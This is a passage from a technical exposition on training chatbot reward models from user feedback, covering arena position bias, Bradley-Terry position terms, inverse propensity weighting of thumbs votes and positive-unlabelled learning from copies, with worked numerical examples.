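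In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic studied Claude conversations that users had voted on between late 2024 and late 2025. A growing share had the potential to distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The researchers could not tell whether the share grew because Claude's conversations had changed or because different people had started voting.

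To check BlenderBot's votes, Xu and colleagues showed messages to crowdworkers, three for each message, and took the majority opinion.

| What the user did | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|
| Liked the message | 89.7% |
| Did not vote | 82.5% |
| Disliked it as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked it as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Disliked it as off topic | 38.4% |
| Disliked it for another reason | 70.5% |

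A like is only weak evidence that a message was good, because crowdworkers also approved of most messages that nobody had voted on. A dislike is more informative, but crowdworkers still called about half of the disliked messages good, after adjusting for how often users gave each reason. These disagreements don't prove that users pressed the wrong button, since the users knew what they had wanted from the chatbot and the crowdworkers had to guess.

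The researchers also trained reward models on the two kinds of judgement. A model trained on about 94,000 user votes, minus some held back for testing, matched crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time. One trained on a quarter as many crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, though it had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of judgement it was trained on. Training on both gave 89.2%, only slightly better than the labels alone.

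Before combining them, the researchers dropped users whose votes too often disagreed with a model trained on other votes. This raised the accuracy of the votes-only model to 82.0%. The filter is a sensible way to remove pranksters, but it also removes honest users with unusual tastes, and an inverse propensity correction might need to give their votes more weight.

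## Choices between responses shown side by side

Choices between two responses on one screen are the chatbot feedback most like search clicks, because the company controls where each response appears. Many of these choices come from arenas, public websites where people type a prompt, compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A low rank in search results stops people from judging a page at all, whereas arena users can easily read both responses, but the position of each response may sway their vote.

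### Which side people favour

The largest set of votes shows no preference for either side. It comes from compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes with a clear winner and found that response A won 49.94% of the time. A preference of even half a percentage point would almost certainly have shown up in so many votes. However, Zilinskas et al. call the even split consistent with the "balanced construction" of the dataset. If its compilers reassigned the labels A and B, the split would be even whichever side voters favoured.

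Other studies with two options found a slight lean towards the second. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests how well models play social roles, annotators chose option B in 43.63% of comparisons and option A in 39.23%. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people read or listen to pairs of responses and rate each from 1 to 100. On average they rated the second response 2.61 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 4.65), and the effect was about the same for text and audio. Participants got the responses one after the other, so the result may not apply to responses shown together. The effect is also small compared with the 42-point average gap between the two ratings when people who read the responses declared a winner, so it would change the winner only when the ratings were close.

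Position has a stronger effect in longer lists. Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, when it switched to random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, used the change as a natural experiment, looking at votes on Stack Overflow, the largest of the sites, where two answers had the same score. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it was always listed above the newer one than when the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, its chance of getting the vote was about 0.45 when listed above the newer one and 0.35 under random order. Random order puts it above the newer one half the time, so its chance when listed below must have been about 0.25, and moving up nearly doubled it.

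The advantage of being first grew with the number of answers. In a laboratory version, Burghardt and colleagues asked paid workers to pick the best answer from randomly ordered lists. The workers favoured the top answers when there were eight but the second answer when there were two, and the researchers could not explain why. A developer therefore can't apply a bias measured on long lists to pairs, because even its direction may be wrong.

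Language models that act as judges need separate treatment because their order effects can be far larger. In *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one judge saw the same pairs in both orders and chose the first response more than 99% of the time. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), many of them small or old models, picked the first slot in both orders for an average of 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders for 4.2%.

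Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, applied the same kind of test to people and models. Someone choosing at random would pick the first slot both times in about a quarter of pairs. People did so in 20% of pairs, which is no evidence of bias, while several models did so in more than 50%. A correction estimated from a model's judgements would therefore be much too strong for human votes.

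### A position term in the Bradley-Terry model

To allow for position, a developer can add one number to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen) = σ(r_A − r_B + β)

Here A is the response on the left and β is the effect of being on the left, which is positive if that side is favoured and negative if the right is. Like home advantage in football, it changes a response's chance of winning without changing its quality. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) traces the term to Davidson and Beaver, who introduced it in 1977 as a factor that multiplies the odds. If annotators in *SocialArena* saw each pair in random order, their votes imply a β of about −0.11.

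Suppose response X is truly better than Y by one point and β is 0.5. With X on the left, people choose it σ(1.5), or 82%, of the time. From this figure alone, a developer can't tell whether X leads by 1 with a pull of 0.5, leads by 1.5 with no pull, or is no better than Y and owes everything to its slot. As with swapped search results, showing X on the right as well settles the question. Converting the two win rates to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) gives

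X on the left: gap + β = 1.5

X on the right: gap − β = 0.5

Half the sum is the gap, 1, and half the difference is β, 0.5.

Nobody has to see the same pair twice. If β is the same for all pairs, a developer can estimate it from many different pairs in random order, while the reward model learns the scores. But the log must record the slots. Preference datasets often keep only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, which throws this information away. With a slot label s, equal to 1 if the chosen response was on the left and −1 if it was on the right, the training loss becomes

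loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + β · s)

Afterwards the developer drops β and uses only the scores, as a search engine uses only the relevance tower of a two-tower model. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a term in its study of what makes users prefer one data analysis to another, but doesn't report the term's value.

### What random order achieves on its own

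Many developers randomise the order and leave β out. The win rate of X is then the average over its two slots:

pooled win rate = ½ [σ(gap + β) + σ(gap − β)]

For a true gap of 1, this gives:

| β | X wins on the left | X wins on the right | Pooled win rate | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The better response always wins more comparisons overall, even when β is 2 and it loses most of those in which it is shown on the right. But its lead looks smaller than it is, because the sigmoid flattens towards 100%, so a good response gains less from the favoured slot than it loses in the other.

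Liu and colleagues prove that when two responses are nearly equal in quality, the implied gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the share of people who would pick the left of two equally good responses minus the share who would pick the right. When β is 0.5, D is about 0.24 and the gap shrinks by 6%. With the β of −0.11 from *SocialArena*, it shrinks by only about 0.3%, so leaving out the term makes almost no difference to the implied gap if human biases are usually that small.

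The shrinkage is proportionally greater for small gaps between reward scores than for large ones. With β at 2, a gap of 1 falls to 45% of its true size and a gap of 3 to 61%. Even a large shrinkage would do little harm if it were uniform, because halving every reward score has the same effect on the chatbot as doubling τ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference version, and developers tune τ anyway.

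Position bias may also vary between voters. *OSCAR* shows that a judge with a strong position bias looks like one who can't tell good responses from bad. Its evidence comes from language models, but the mathematics would apply to people too. A developer who discards voters whose choices look random could therefore lose some who judge well but favor one side.

A single β can't detect voters who lean in opposite directions. If half the voters have a β of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, X wins 72% of the time in either slot, so the estimated β is zero and the implied gap is still 0.94. The even split in compar:IA's votes therefore wouldn't prove that individual voters have no position bias, even if the labels reflect the original slots.

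### Why weighting is seldom needed

Inverse propensity weighting makes up for judgements that are missing from the log. The log records a side-by-side vote whichever slot the winner held, so position doesn't cause any votes to be missing. And if each response has a 50% chance of appearing on the left, every vote gets the same weight, 1/0.5 = 2, so the weighting doesn't change the votes' relative influence.

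Weights do matter if the company favours one arrangement. Suppose it puts a new model's responses on the right in 900 of 1,000 comparisons. The new model is better by 0.3, but the left-hand slot has a pull of 0.5. The new model wins 45% of the time on the right and 69% on the left:

Unweighted: (405 + 69) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 47%

Weighted: (405/0.9 + 69/0.1) ÷ (900/0.9 + 100/0.1) = 1,140 ÷ 2,000 = 57%

The wrong model comes out ahead in the raw votes, and inverse propensity weighting corrects this. But weighting only reproduces the result that random order would have given, which implies a gap of 0.28. Including a position term recovers the full gap of 0.3, so it is the better correction even here.

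Many language-model judges report a probability for each response, which allows another way to correct position bias. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) multiply the odds of the first response by a constant, chosen so that each position wins half the time over a set of pairs shown in both orders. A human vote has no probability to adjust, so a developer can correct the model fitted to many votes but not the votes themselves.

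### Half-read responses

Randomising the order of the responses helps when position slightly sways every voter, but it works less well when some voters never read one of the responses. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, list this failure to read both responses among the arena's remaining biases, along with voting based on length or tone.

The problem is easier to see in *Copilot Arena* (2025), a code editor add-on that shows two suggested completions, one above the other, in random order. Programmers press tab to accept the top one and shift+tab to accept the bottom one. Some may accept the top one without looking at the other. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) therefore reuses only the votes for the bottom completion.

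This filter can work well. Suppose 30% of programmers always accept the top completion and the rest, the careful readers, compare the two fairly. X is again better by 1, so careful readers choose it 73% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons, X is at the bottom in 500, and 256 of the 350 careful readers choose it. In the other 500, Y is at the bottom, and 94 of the 350 careful readers choose it. X's share of the votes for the bottom completion is therefore 256 ÷ 350, or the correct 73%. Counting all the votes would give X 66%, which implies a gap of 0.67 instead of 1. A vote for the bottom completion resembles a click on a low-ranked result, since it shows that the user looked that far.

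But the filter overestimates the gap if everyone reads both completions and merely leans towards the top one. With a β of 0.5, X's share of the bottom votes is 77%, which implies a gap of 1.23. The filter can also fail if programmers take the top completion whenever it seems good enough, as in the cascade model, because whether they read the bottom one then depends on the quality of the top one. A developer needs to know which of these habits is common, and may not be able to tell from the votes alone.

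### Response speed

Swapping the slots can't cancel the effect of speed, because a slow model is slow in either slot. Termignon and colleagues warn that people may think less of a slow response even if its text is just as good. An arena can avoid part of the problem by hiding both responses until both are ready.

The effect may differ for long tasks. The average analysis in *DSArena* took 12 minutes, and the slower of the two analyses being compared won 69% of the time. Slower analyses still had an advantage after Sun and colleagues allowed for which models were competing and for features such as the number of charts. Only 11% of the votes with a stated reason mentioned speed. But these figures come from completed comparisons. Some users stopped the slower analysis once the other had finished, and four-fifths of those stops came within ten minutes, so the votes may over-represent patient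 people.

Waiting also affects whether people choose. In *Copilot Arena*, the longer the slower completion took, the less likely programmers were to accept either one. A log of accepted completions therefore contains fewer comparisons involving slow models. A developer who records the delays can estimate how the propensity to choose varies with them.

### Skipped comparisons and prompts without one

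By February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts and about 250,000 votes. A conversation can contain several prompts, so the share of comparisons without a vote is smaller than these totals suggest, but many visitors evidently left without voting.

Skipping is harmless to the estimated gap if people who prefer X are as likely to vote as those who prefer Y. If they aren't, the log-odds of a recorded vote for X are

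gap ± β + log(q_X / q_Y)

where q_X and q_Y are the chances that people who prefer X or Y go on to vote. The sign of β is plus when X is on the left and minus when it is on the right. Suppose X is long and Y is short, and 60% of readers prefer X. Those who like short answers are also less patient, and only 5% of them vote, compared with 10% of the others. For every 1,000 readers, X gets 60 votes and Y gets 20, so X appears to have 75% support. Swapping the slots reveals β because its sign changes. The last term stays the same in both orders, so it looks exactly like a difference in quality.

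The remaining selection is in which prompts get a comparison. A company that offers comparisons on a random 1% of prompts gets a representative sample of prompts. If it offers comparisons on 5% of coding prompts and 1% of the rest, weights of 20 and 100 restore the original mix, and the propensities are exact because the company set them. Weighting can't correct for medical conversations if the company never offers comparisons in them, because there are no votes to weight.

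Arenas have less control over prompts, because users write them. compar:IA may publish any prompt, so people are often reluctant to enter confidential or work-related questions. Termignon and colleagues think this leaves few prompts about law, healthcare and company decisions, and that visitors may write short prompts to test the models rather than to get help with real tasks. The arena can't estimate how often people withhold confidential or work-related questions, because it records only the prompts they enter.

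## Weighting thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes by the chance of voting

Most chatbot users see one response at a time, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside it. When voting is optional, about 95% or more of responses get no vote. Because the votes include both likes and dislikes, a developer doesn't have to treat a missing vote as a dislike. The developer can train on the votes alone and weight them to also represent the responses that got no vote.

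### The weighted loss

In this section, x stands for everything the developer knows about the occasion: the prompt, the response, the user's history and the design of the buttons. The voting propensity p(x) is the chance of a vote given all of that. Write ℓ for the usual single-vote loss, with a label of 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Then

weighted loss = (1/N) × sum over voted responses of ℓ / p(x)

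N is the number of responses users received, including those without votes. Responses without votes add nothing to the sum, so this loss has no negative weights, unlike the pointwise loss for clicks. The reward model's score still depends only on the prompt and response, but the propensity model can also use facts unrelated to quality, such as how many times the user has voted before.

The log records whether each response got a vote, so the developer can fit p(x) by training an ordinary classifier to predict votes. This looks easy compared with estimating examination in search, where nobody knows which results a user looked at.

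Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues proved in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) that this kind of weighting gives unbiased estimates when users choose which films and songs to rate. The proof requires that every possible rating has some chance of being logged and that the weights use the true chances. The ratings don't have to be independent of each other. If casting one vote makes a user more likely to cast another, the weighted average is still unbiased, though it varies more.

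In that proof, the chance belongs to one particular user rating one particular item, so it can depend on what the user thinks of the item. A chatbot developer has only p(x), a prediction from recorded facts. The two are interchangeable if

P(vote | x, satisfied) = P(vote | x, dissatisfied) = p(x)

In words, among occasions that look identical to the developer, satisfied and dissatisfied users must vote at the same rate.

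Suppose this holds and a chatbot gives the same answer to 14,500 people. Of these, 4,500 use a website where the buttons are always visible, and 2% of them vote. The other 10,000 use a phone app that hides the buttons in a menu, and 0.1% vote. The website yields 90 votes, 72 of them positive, and the app yields 10 votes, 5 of them positive.

Unweighted: (72 + 5) ÷ 100 = 77%

Weighted: (72 × 50 + 5 × 1,000) ÷ (90 × 50 + 10 × 1,000) = 8,600 ÷ 14,500 ≈ 59%

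The app's users seem harder to please and make up more than two-thirds of the audience, but they cast only a tenth of the votes. Weighting each vote by the inverse of the chance of voting counts these users in proportion to their share of the audience.

### The cost of unequal weights

The weighted figure now depends heavily on ten people. If one more of the app's votes had been positive, the estimate would have been 66% instead of 59%. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted votes that would give an equally precise estimate:

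effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

For 90 votes of weight 50 and 10 votes of weight 1,000, this is

14,500² ÷ (90 × 50² + 10 × 1,000²) = 210,250,000 ÷ 10,225,000 ≈ 21

The developer has 100 votes but only about 21 votes' worth of information. The formula assumes that verdicts vary about as much among app users as among website users. Capping the weights at 200 would raise the effective sample size to about 68, but the estimate would go back up to 71%, because the cap again gives app users too little weight.

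When everyone votes at the same rate, weighting has no effect. Each vote gets the same weight, which cancels when the developer divides by the sum of the weights. Schnabel and colleagues point out that this self-normalised estimate is then algebraically the same as the raw average. A company that divides all its votes by an overall voting rate of 1.6% therefore hasn't corrected the average.

### Two worlds with the same votes

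The weighted loss can fail completely even when p(x) is exactly right. In each of two hypothetical worlds, 10,000 users receive a response and the developer has no information that distinguishes the users.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of satisfied users who vote | 1% | 1.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 80 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of dissatisfied users who vote | 4% | 1.6% |
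| Thumbs-down | 80 | 80 |
| Voting propensity p(x) | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Weighted estimate of satisfaction | 50% | 50% |
| True satisfaction | 80% | 50% |

Both logs contain 160 votes from 10,000 responses. Dividing the 80 thumbs-up by 0.016 gives 5,000 satisfied users in either world, which is 3,000 too few in World 1. A larger log would have the same proportions, and a more accurate classifier would still predict 1.6%, because 1.6% of responses do receive a vote.

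Doubly robust estimation also fails, although in principle it suits votes better than clicks because the log records who voted. A model trained on these votes predicts 50% satisfaction, which matches the share of thumbs-up votes, so the correction is zero.

World 1 is an example of verdict-dependent voting. *A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that identification is generally impossible when data are missing not at random, apart from some special cases, and that recommender-system researchers have rarely discussed the problem.

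The votes on BlenderBot 3 look rather like World 1. Users liked and disliked its messages about equally often, but crowdworkers rated 82.5% of the messages without votes as good. If the crowdworkers judged as the users would have, dissatisfied users were between four and five times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. That assumption is very uncertain, since the crowdworkers had to guess what the users wanted. The skew can also go the other way, so a developer can't safely assume either direction. Schnabel and colleagues describe film services where people mostly watch and rate films they like, so low ratings are more often missing.

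### When the error cancels

For a reward model, a wrong satisfaction rate isn't always a problem. Let a be the chance that a satisfied user votes and b the chance that a dissatisfied user votes. With plenty of data, a model trained on votes learns

log-odds of a thumbs-up among votes = log-odds of satisfaction + log(a/b)

In World 1, the log-odds of satisfaction are log 4, or about 1.39, and log(a/b) is −1.39. They add up to 0, which is the log-odds of 50%.

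If a/b were the same for every response, every score would be off by the same amount. The error would cancel, because only differences between scores matter when the developer trains the chatbot. It would also cancel if a/b varied only between prompts, because training compares responses to the same prompt. It doesn't cancel if a/b varies between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a curt answer and a friendly answer each satisfy 80% of readers, but dissatisfied readers are four times as likely as satisfied ones to vote on the curt answer and only twice as likely to vote on the friendly one. Then 50% of votes on the curt answer will be positive, compared with 67% on the friendly one.

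Even a shift that cancels can harm training. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative votes on Meta's social chatbots varied significantly between activities such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model could therefore predict votes well by recognising the activity, without learning much about the quality of the response. Their models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in the previous turn. We can't tell from the votes alone whether people doing role-play were happier with the chatbot or just had different voting habits.

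### Recording signs of the verdict

One way to reduce the problem is to put more into x, particularly things that reveal what the user thought. Suppose that in World 1, half of the 2,000 dissatisfied users complain in their next message, and 7% of these complainers vote. The other dissatisfied users say nothing and vote at 1%, the same rate as satisfied users. This produces the familiar 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, but the developer can now calculate two propensities:

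| | Users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complained | 1,000 | 0 | 70 | 7% |
| Did not complain | 9,000 | 80 | 10 | 1% |

Weighting gives 80/0.01 = 8,000 satisfied users and 70/0.07 + 10/0.01 = 2,000 dissatisfied ones, which is correct.

The correction works because, among users who complained and among those who didn't, whether a user liked the response doesn't affect their chance of voting. This is unlikely to be true of real users. People who are annoyed enough to press thumbs-down but not to write a complaint would still be overrepresented among the votes of users who didn't complain. The correction should usually improve the estimate if complaints account for much of the extra voting by dissatisfied users, but the developer can't tell from the log how much bias remains.

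### Asking a random sample of users

A more dependable remedy is to ask some users at random for a verdict, rather than relying only on those who choose to vote. In World 1, the company could ask 400 randomly chosen users whether the response was satisfactory. About 320 would say yes, giving an estimate of 80% with a margin of error of about four points.

With this figure, the developer can work out a separate voting propensity for each verdict. Schnabel and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

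P(vote | verdict) = P(verdict | vote) × P(vote) ÷ P(verdict)

Satisfied: 0.5 × 0.016 ÷ 0.8 = 1%

Dissatisfied: 0.5 × 0.016 ÷ 0.2 = 4%

Each thumbs-up now gets a weight of 100 and each thumbs-down a weight of 25, so the weighted totals match the 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied users. The developer needs these propensities only for responses with votes, where the user's verdict is known.

Schnabel and colleagues first tested verdict-specific weights in a simulation based on film ratings. They filled in a complete table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then hid about 95% of it. Four-star and five-star ratings were equally likely to remain visible, three-star ratings were a quarter as likely, and one-star ratings were 1/64 as likely. They then estimated the average error of several sets of predictions. One set was perfect except that it predicted five stars for many one-star ratings,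 and another made the same number of mistakes by predicting five stars for four-star ratings. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Estimates from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, so the set with the worse mistakes looked far better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors almost exactly. Weighting can therefore work even when the chance of rating depends strongly on the verdict, provided the developer knows how strongly.

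Schnabel and colleagues also tried real ratings, using the Yahoo music data, in which 15,400 users gave more than 300,000 ratings to songs they had chosen themselves. Yahoo had also asked 5,400 of these users to rate ten random songs each. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities and kept the rest for testing. Weighting cut the mean squared error of the predicted ratings from 1.89 to 0.99.

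In a second test, 290 paid workers shopped for a coat in a simulated online store, then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time the researchers estimated propensities from features of the workers and the coats, such as age group and coat type, and assumed that how much a worker liked a coat didn't affect the chance of rating it. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two datasets differ in too many ways to compare the methods fairly, but the error fell more where the researchers used random ratings to estimate propensities.

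These results measure how accurately a model predicts ratings, but a reward model has to choose between responses. A single pair of voting rates is of little use for that. If the model is flexible enough to fit the votes, multiplying the weight of every thumbs-down by the same factor shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The developer needs to know how a/b differs between kinds of response. With 50 kinds and 400 answers for each, the survey would need 20,000 answers, which is large enough to be a training set itself.

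*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes ways to combine a large biased log with a small set of unbiased ratings. Unbiased ratings are costly and few, so methods such as AutoDebias use them to correct the models that estimate propensities and fill in missing ratings. The main model trains on the biased log, and the method adjusts these corrections until the main model also does well on the unbiased ratings.

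Surveys have missing answers too. If 360 of the 400 chosen users reply and 288 of them are satisfied, the share of all 400 who are satisfied could be anything from 72% to 82%, depending on the 40 who didn't reply. Even so, the survey is much better than a log with 1.6% of the verdicts. If only 40 people replied, it would have nearly the same problem as the buttons. A company could block the chat until the user answers, but some people would then press whichever button is closer.

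### Inviting votes at random

A company can also vary how prominently it asks for votes. It might show most users the usual small buttons and ask a random tenth of users, in a question below the response, whether it helped. Companies already have the systems to do this. When Nie and colleagues tested new models, they typically assigned a random 10% of traffic to each version and compared a week of results.

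Such an invitation is the closest counterpart to a change of rank in search, unless the question itself irritates people and changes their verdicts.

Suppose that in World 1 the invitation raises voting from 1% to 19.5% among satisfied users and from 4% to 50% among dissatisfied users. Out of every 10,000 invited users, 1,560 give a thumbs-up and 1,000 a thumbs-down, so 61% of votes are positive, up from 50% without the invitation. Random assignment makes the invited and uninvited groups equally satisfied, so the change proves that whether users vote depends on their verdict in at least one of these groups.

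An unchanged share of thumbs-up votes doesn't show that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to vote. If the invitation had multiplied both voting rates by five, there would have been 400 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down votes. The share would have stayed at 50%, even though dissatisfied users were still four times as likely to vote as satisfied users.

In search, the ratios between propensities are enough because the one unknown scale doesn't affect the order of results. Votes have two unknown scales, one for satisfied users and one for dissatisfied users, so the ratios aren't enough. With the invitation, thumbs-up votes became 19.5 times as common and thumbs-down votes 12.5 times as common, but we can't work out from these increases how many users were satisfied to begin with.

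A selection model fills the gap with an assumption. It fits two equations together, one for the verdict and one for whether the user votes. Ovaisi and colleagues adapted a method of this kind from wage economics for search. Here the developer might assume that the invitation multiplies the odds of voting by the same factor for satisfied and dissatisfied users. Under that assumption, only the correct satisfaction rate of 80%, with a factor of 24, fits all four counts.

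But the same four counts would arise if 50% of users were satisfied, everyone voted at 1.6% without an invitation, and the invitation appealed more to satisfied users, so that 31% of them voted when invited, compared with 20% of the others. Only the assumption rules out this possibility. A weak invitation makes the satisfaction rate even harder to estimate, because odds and probabilities are almost equal when few people vote. Under the assumption, thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes then rise by nearly the same factor whatever the satisfaction rate, so the counts provide almost no information about it.

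Published results for models that fit ratings and missingness together are mixed. In Schnabel and colleagues' comparison on the Yahoo data, a 2014 model of this type had a squared error of 2.18, worse than making no correction. A 2009 model had reached 1.12, not much worse than weighting.

### Reporting a range

A developer who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still use the votes to calculate a range for the share of satisfied users. In the original log, at least 80 of the 10,000 users were satisfied and at least 80 were dissatisfied, so the share lies between 0.8% and 99.2%. That range is too wide to be useful, but it narrows as more people vote. With the strong invitation it runs from 15.6% to 90%, and if 90% of users voted it would be ten points wide.

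A modest assumption narrows it further. Since

odds of satisfaction = (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) × (b ÷ a)

a developer who is willing to say that dissatisfied users are between one and four times as likely to vote can conclude that satisfaction is between 50% and 80%. The two worlds are the ends of this range.

The same formula shows how much voting habits would have to differ to change the result of a comparison. Suppose one response has 120 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, while another has 80 of each. The odds are 3 and 1. For the second response to be at least as good, b/a would have to be at least three times as large for it as for the first. That seems unlikely if the responses are two versions of a recipe, but it may not be if one is a refusal and the other a compliment. A cautious developer could train only on comparisons whose result would hold under a plausible difference in voting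 habits, though this would discard the close ones.

### CausalRM

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply propensity weighting to chatbot feedback. It aims to train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. Some of this feedback is wrong because users make mistakes, and the rest is unrepresentative because people prefer to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. *CausalRM* therefore adjusts the loss to account for mistakes and weights each example by the inverse of its propensity.

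Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, set out the mathematics of this combination for recommender systems. Three of its authors also worked on CausalRM. Let m be the chance that a satisfied voter presses thumbs-down, and n the chance that a dissatisfied voter presses thumbs-up. With L_pos and L_neg as the losses for a positive and a negative verdict, the adjusted losses are

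thumbs-up: [(1 − n) · L_pos − m · L_neg] ÷ (1 − m − n)

thumbs-down: [(1 − m) · L_neg − n · L_pos] ÷ (1 − m − n)

The method then divides each loss by the propensity. If the mistake rates m and n are both 10%, a thumbs-up counts as 1.125 L_pos − 0.125 L_neg. A satisfied voter presses the right button nine times in ten, so on average the L_neg terms cancel and L_pos remains. The affine correction for trust bias has the same effect, because it subtracts the clicks that worthless results would get and then rescales. If 80% of voters are satisfied, mistakes at these rates make 74% of votes positive, and (0.74 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 recovers the 80%.

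The developer has to know m and n but can't read them directly from the votes. Li and colleagues assume that the data include at least one case in which a positive verdict is certain and one in which a negative verdict is certain. The highest predicted chance of a positive rating is then 1 − m, and the lowest is n. If the highest prediction is 92%, the method estimates that 8% of satisfied users press the wrong button. This inference is risky for chatbots, because even the best response may displease 8% of readers, and the method would then treat their honest complaints as mistakes.

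The error rates may also vary from one response to another. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares several authors with *CausalRM*, states that such rates generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone. Its method therefore uses a small set of reliable labels, which a company might get from experts or by asking several people about the same response. It adjusts the estimated error rates until the corrected feedback resembles the reliable labels on similar prompts and responses.

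They tested it by flipping labels in three public datasets and keeping 5% of the training labels clean. On HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, a reward model trained on the flipped labels did worse than always predicting the average. A model corrected with a single error rate explained 10% of the variation in the true labels, and one corrected with separate rates for each response explained 34%. But every response in these tests had a label, so the results don't show whether the method works when votes are missing.

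CausalRM's own tests used the same three datasets: HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. These contain a rating for every response but no record of users deciding whether to vote, so any experiment on them has to simulate that decision. Wang and colleagues also used their reward models to train chatbots and reported improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of whether a model avoids harmful outputs. These gains are large, but they depend on how closely the simulated feedback resembles real feedback.

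CausalRM defines a propensity as "the probability of a user providing feedback for a given response". Li and colleagues likewise define theirs as the chance of observing a rating given the features, with no term for the rating itself. That probability is 1.6% in both imaginary worlds, so weights defined this way give 50% in both. The adjustment for mistakes doesn't help, because nobody in either world pressed the wrong button. All 80 thumbs-down in World 1 are sincere, and the problem is that the satisfied users kept quiet.

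These weights correct for responses that attract few votes of either kind. A dull but sound explanation might get a tenth as many votes as a joke, and each vote on it would then count ten times as much. But if people vote when they feel strongly, as Wang and colleagues suppose, the few votes on the explanation may come mainly from people who hated it, and weighting would multiply those unrepresentative votes by ten.

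*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, which also shares authors with CausalRM, did simulate voting that depended on the verdict, by giving each response a chance of feedback based on its true label. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a model trained with ordinary inverse propensity weighting explained 59% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model with no correction. Both explained 15% on UltraFeedback, and on HelpSteer weighting reduced the figure from 12% to 6%. Verdict-dependent voting can't be the only cause of this, because the simulated users could only give positive feedback and the weighted model counted every missing vote as a dislike.

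## Learning from copies and hearts, where silence is ambiguous

A developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes can leave out responses without votes, because the votes record both approval and disapproval. Copies and hearts record only approval, so a reward model trained on copied responses alone would learn to predict approval for everything. The developer has to use the uncopied responses too, but while some of those were bad, others were good answers that people had no reason to paste anywhere, such as the boiling point of water.

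Companies can collect such signals easily. GitHub's usage metrics for Copilot, its coding assistant, count chats, copies and insertions. A programmer who copies and inserts nothing may have found the chat unhelpful, or may have understood the error well enough from it to fix the code by hand.

Unclicked search results are ambiguous in a similar way, as are the unclicked recommendations that Saito and colleagues studied. For copies, the decision to act takes the place of examination:

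P(copy) = v × a

Here v is the chance that a user is satisfied and a is the chance that a satisfied user copies the response. If a response satisfies 60% of users and 20% of those copy it, its copy rate is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

### Positive and unlabelled examples

Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. Some positive examples have labels, and everything else could be positive or negative. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the example of wildlife records, which list where people have seen a species, but it may also live in places with no record. In surveys about illegal drugs, people who admit to using them are the labelled positives, and some of those who deny it have used them too.

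The usual assumption is that labels are "selected completely at random", meaning that every positive example has the same chance of a label. For copies, this would mean that a is the same for every response. A developer who knew that a was 0.2 could divide each copy rate by 0.2 to get the share of satisfied users. Even without knowing a, the developer could use copy rates to rank responses by that share, because dividing every rate by the same number doesn't change their order.

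Real users don't copy so evenly. They may copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy friendly conversation, however much they enjoy it. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) allow for such differences by letting the chance of a label vary with an example's features. They point out that ordinary inverse propensity weighting can't work here, because negative examples have no chance of a label. Dissatisfied users leave no labels to reweight, and the library survey would have had the same problem if no employed residents had returned a form.

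Bekker and colleagues instead weight the examples as the corrected loss for clicks does, but use *a* in place of the examination probability. If 120 of 1,000 users copy a response and *a* is 0.2, the copies represent 120 / 0.2 = 600 satisfied users, which leaves 400 dissatisfied ones.

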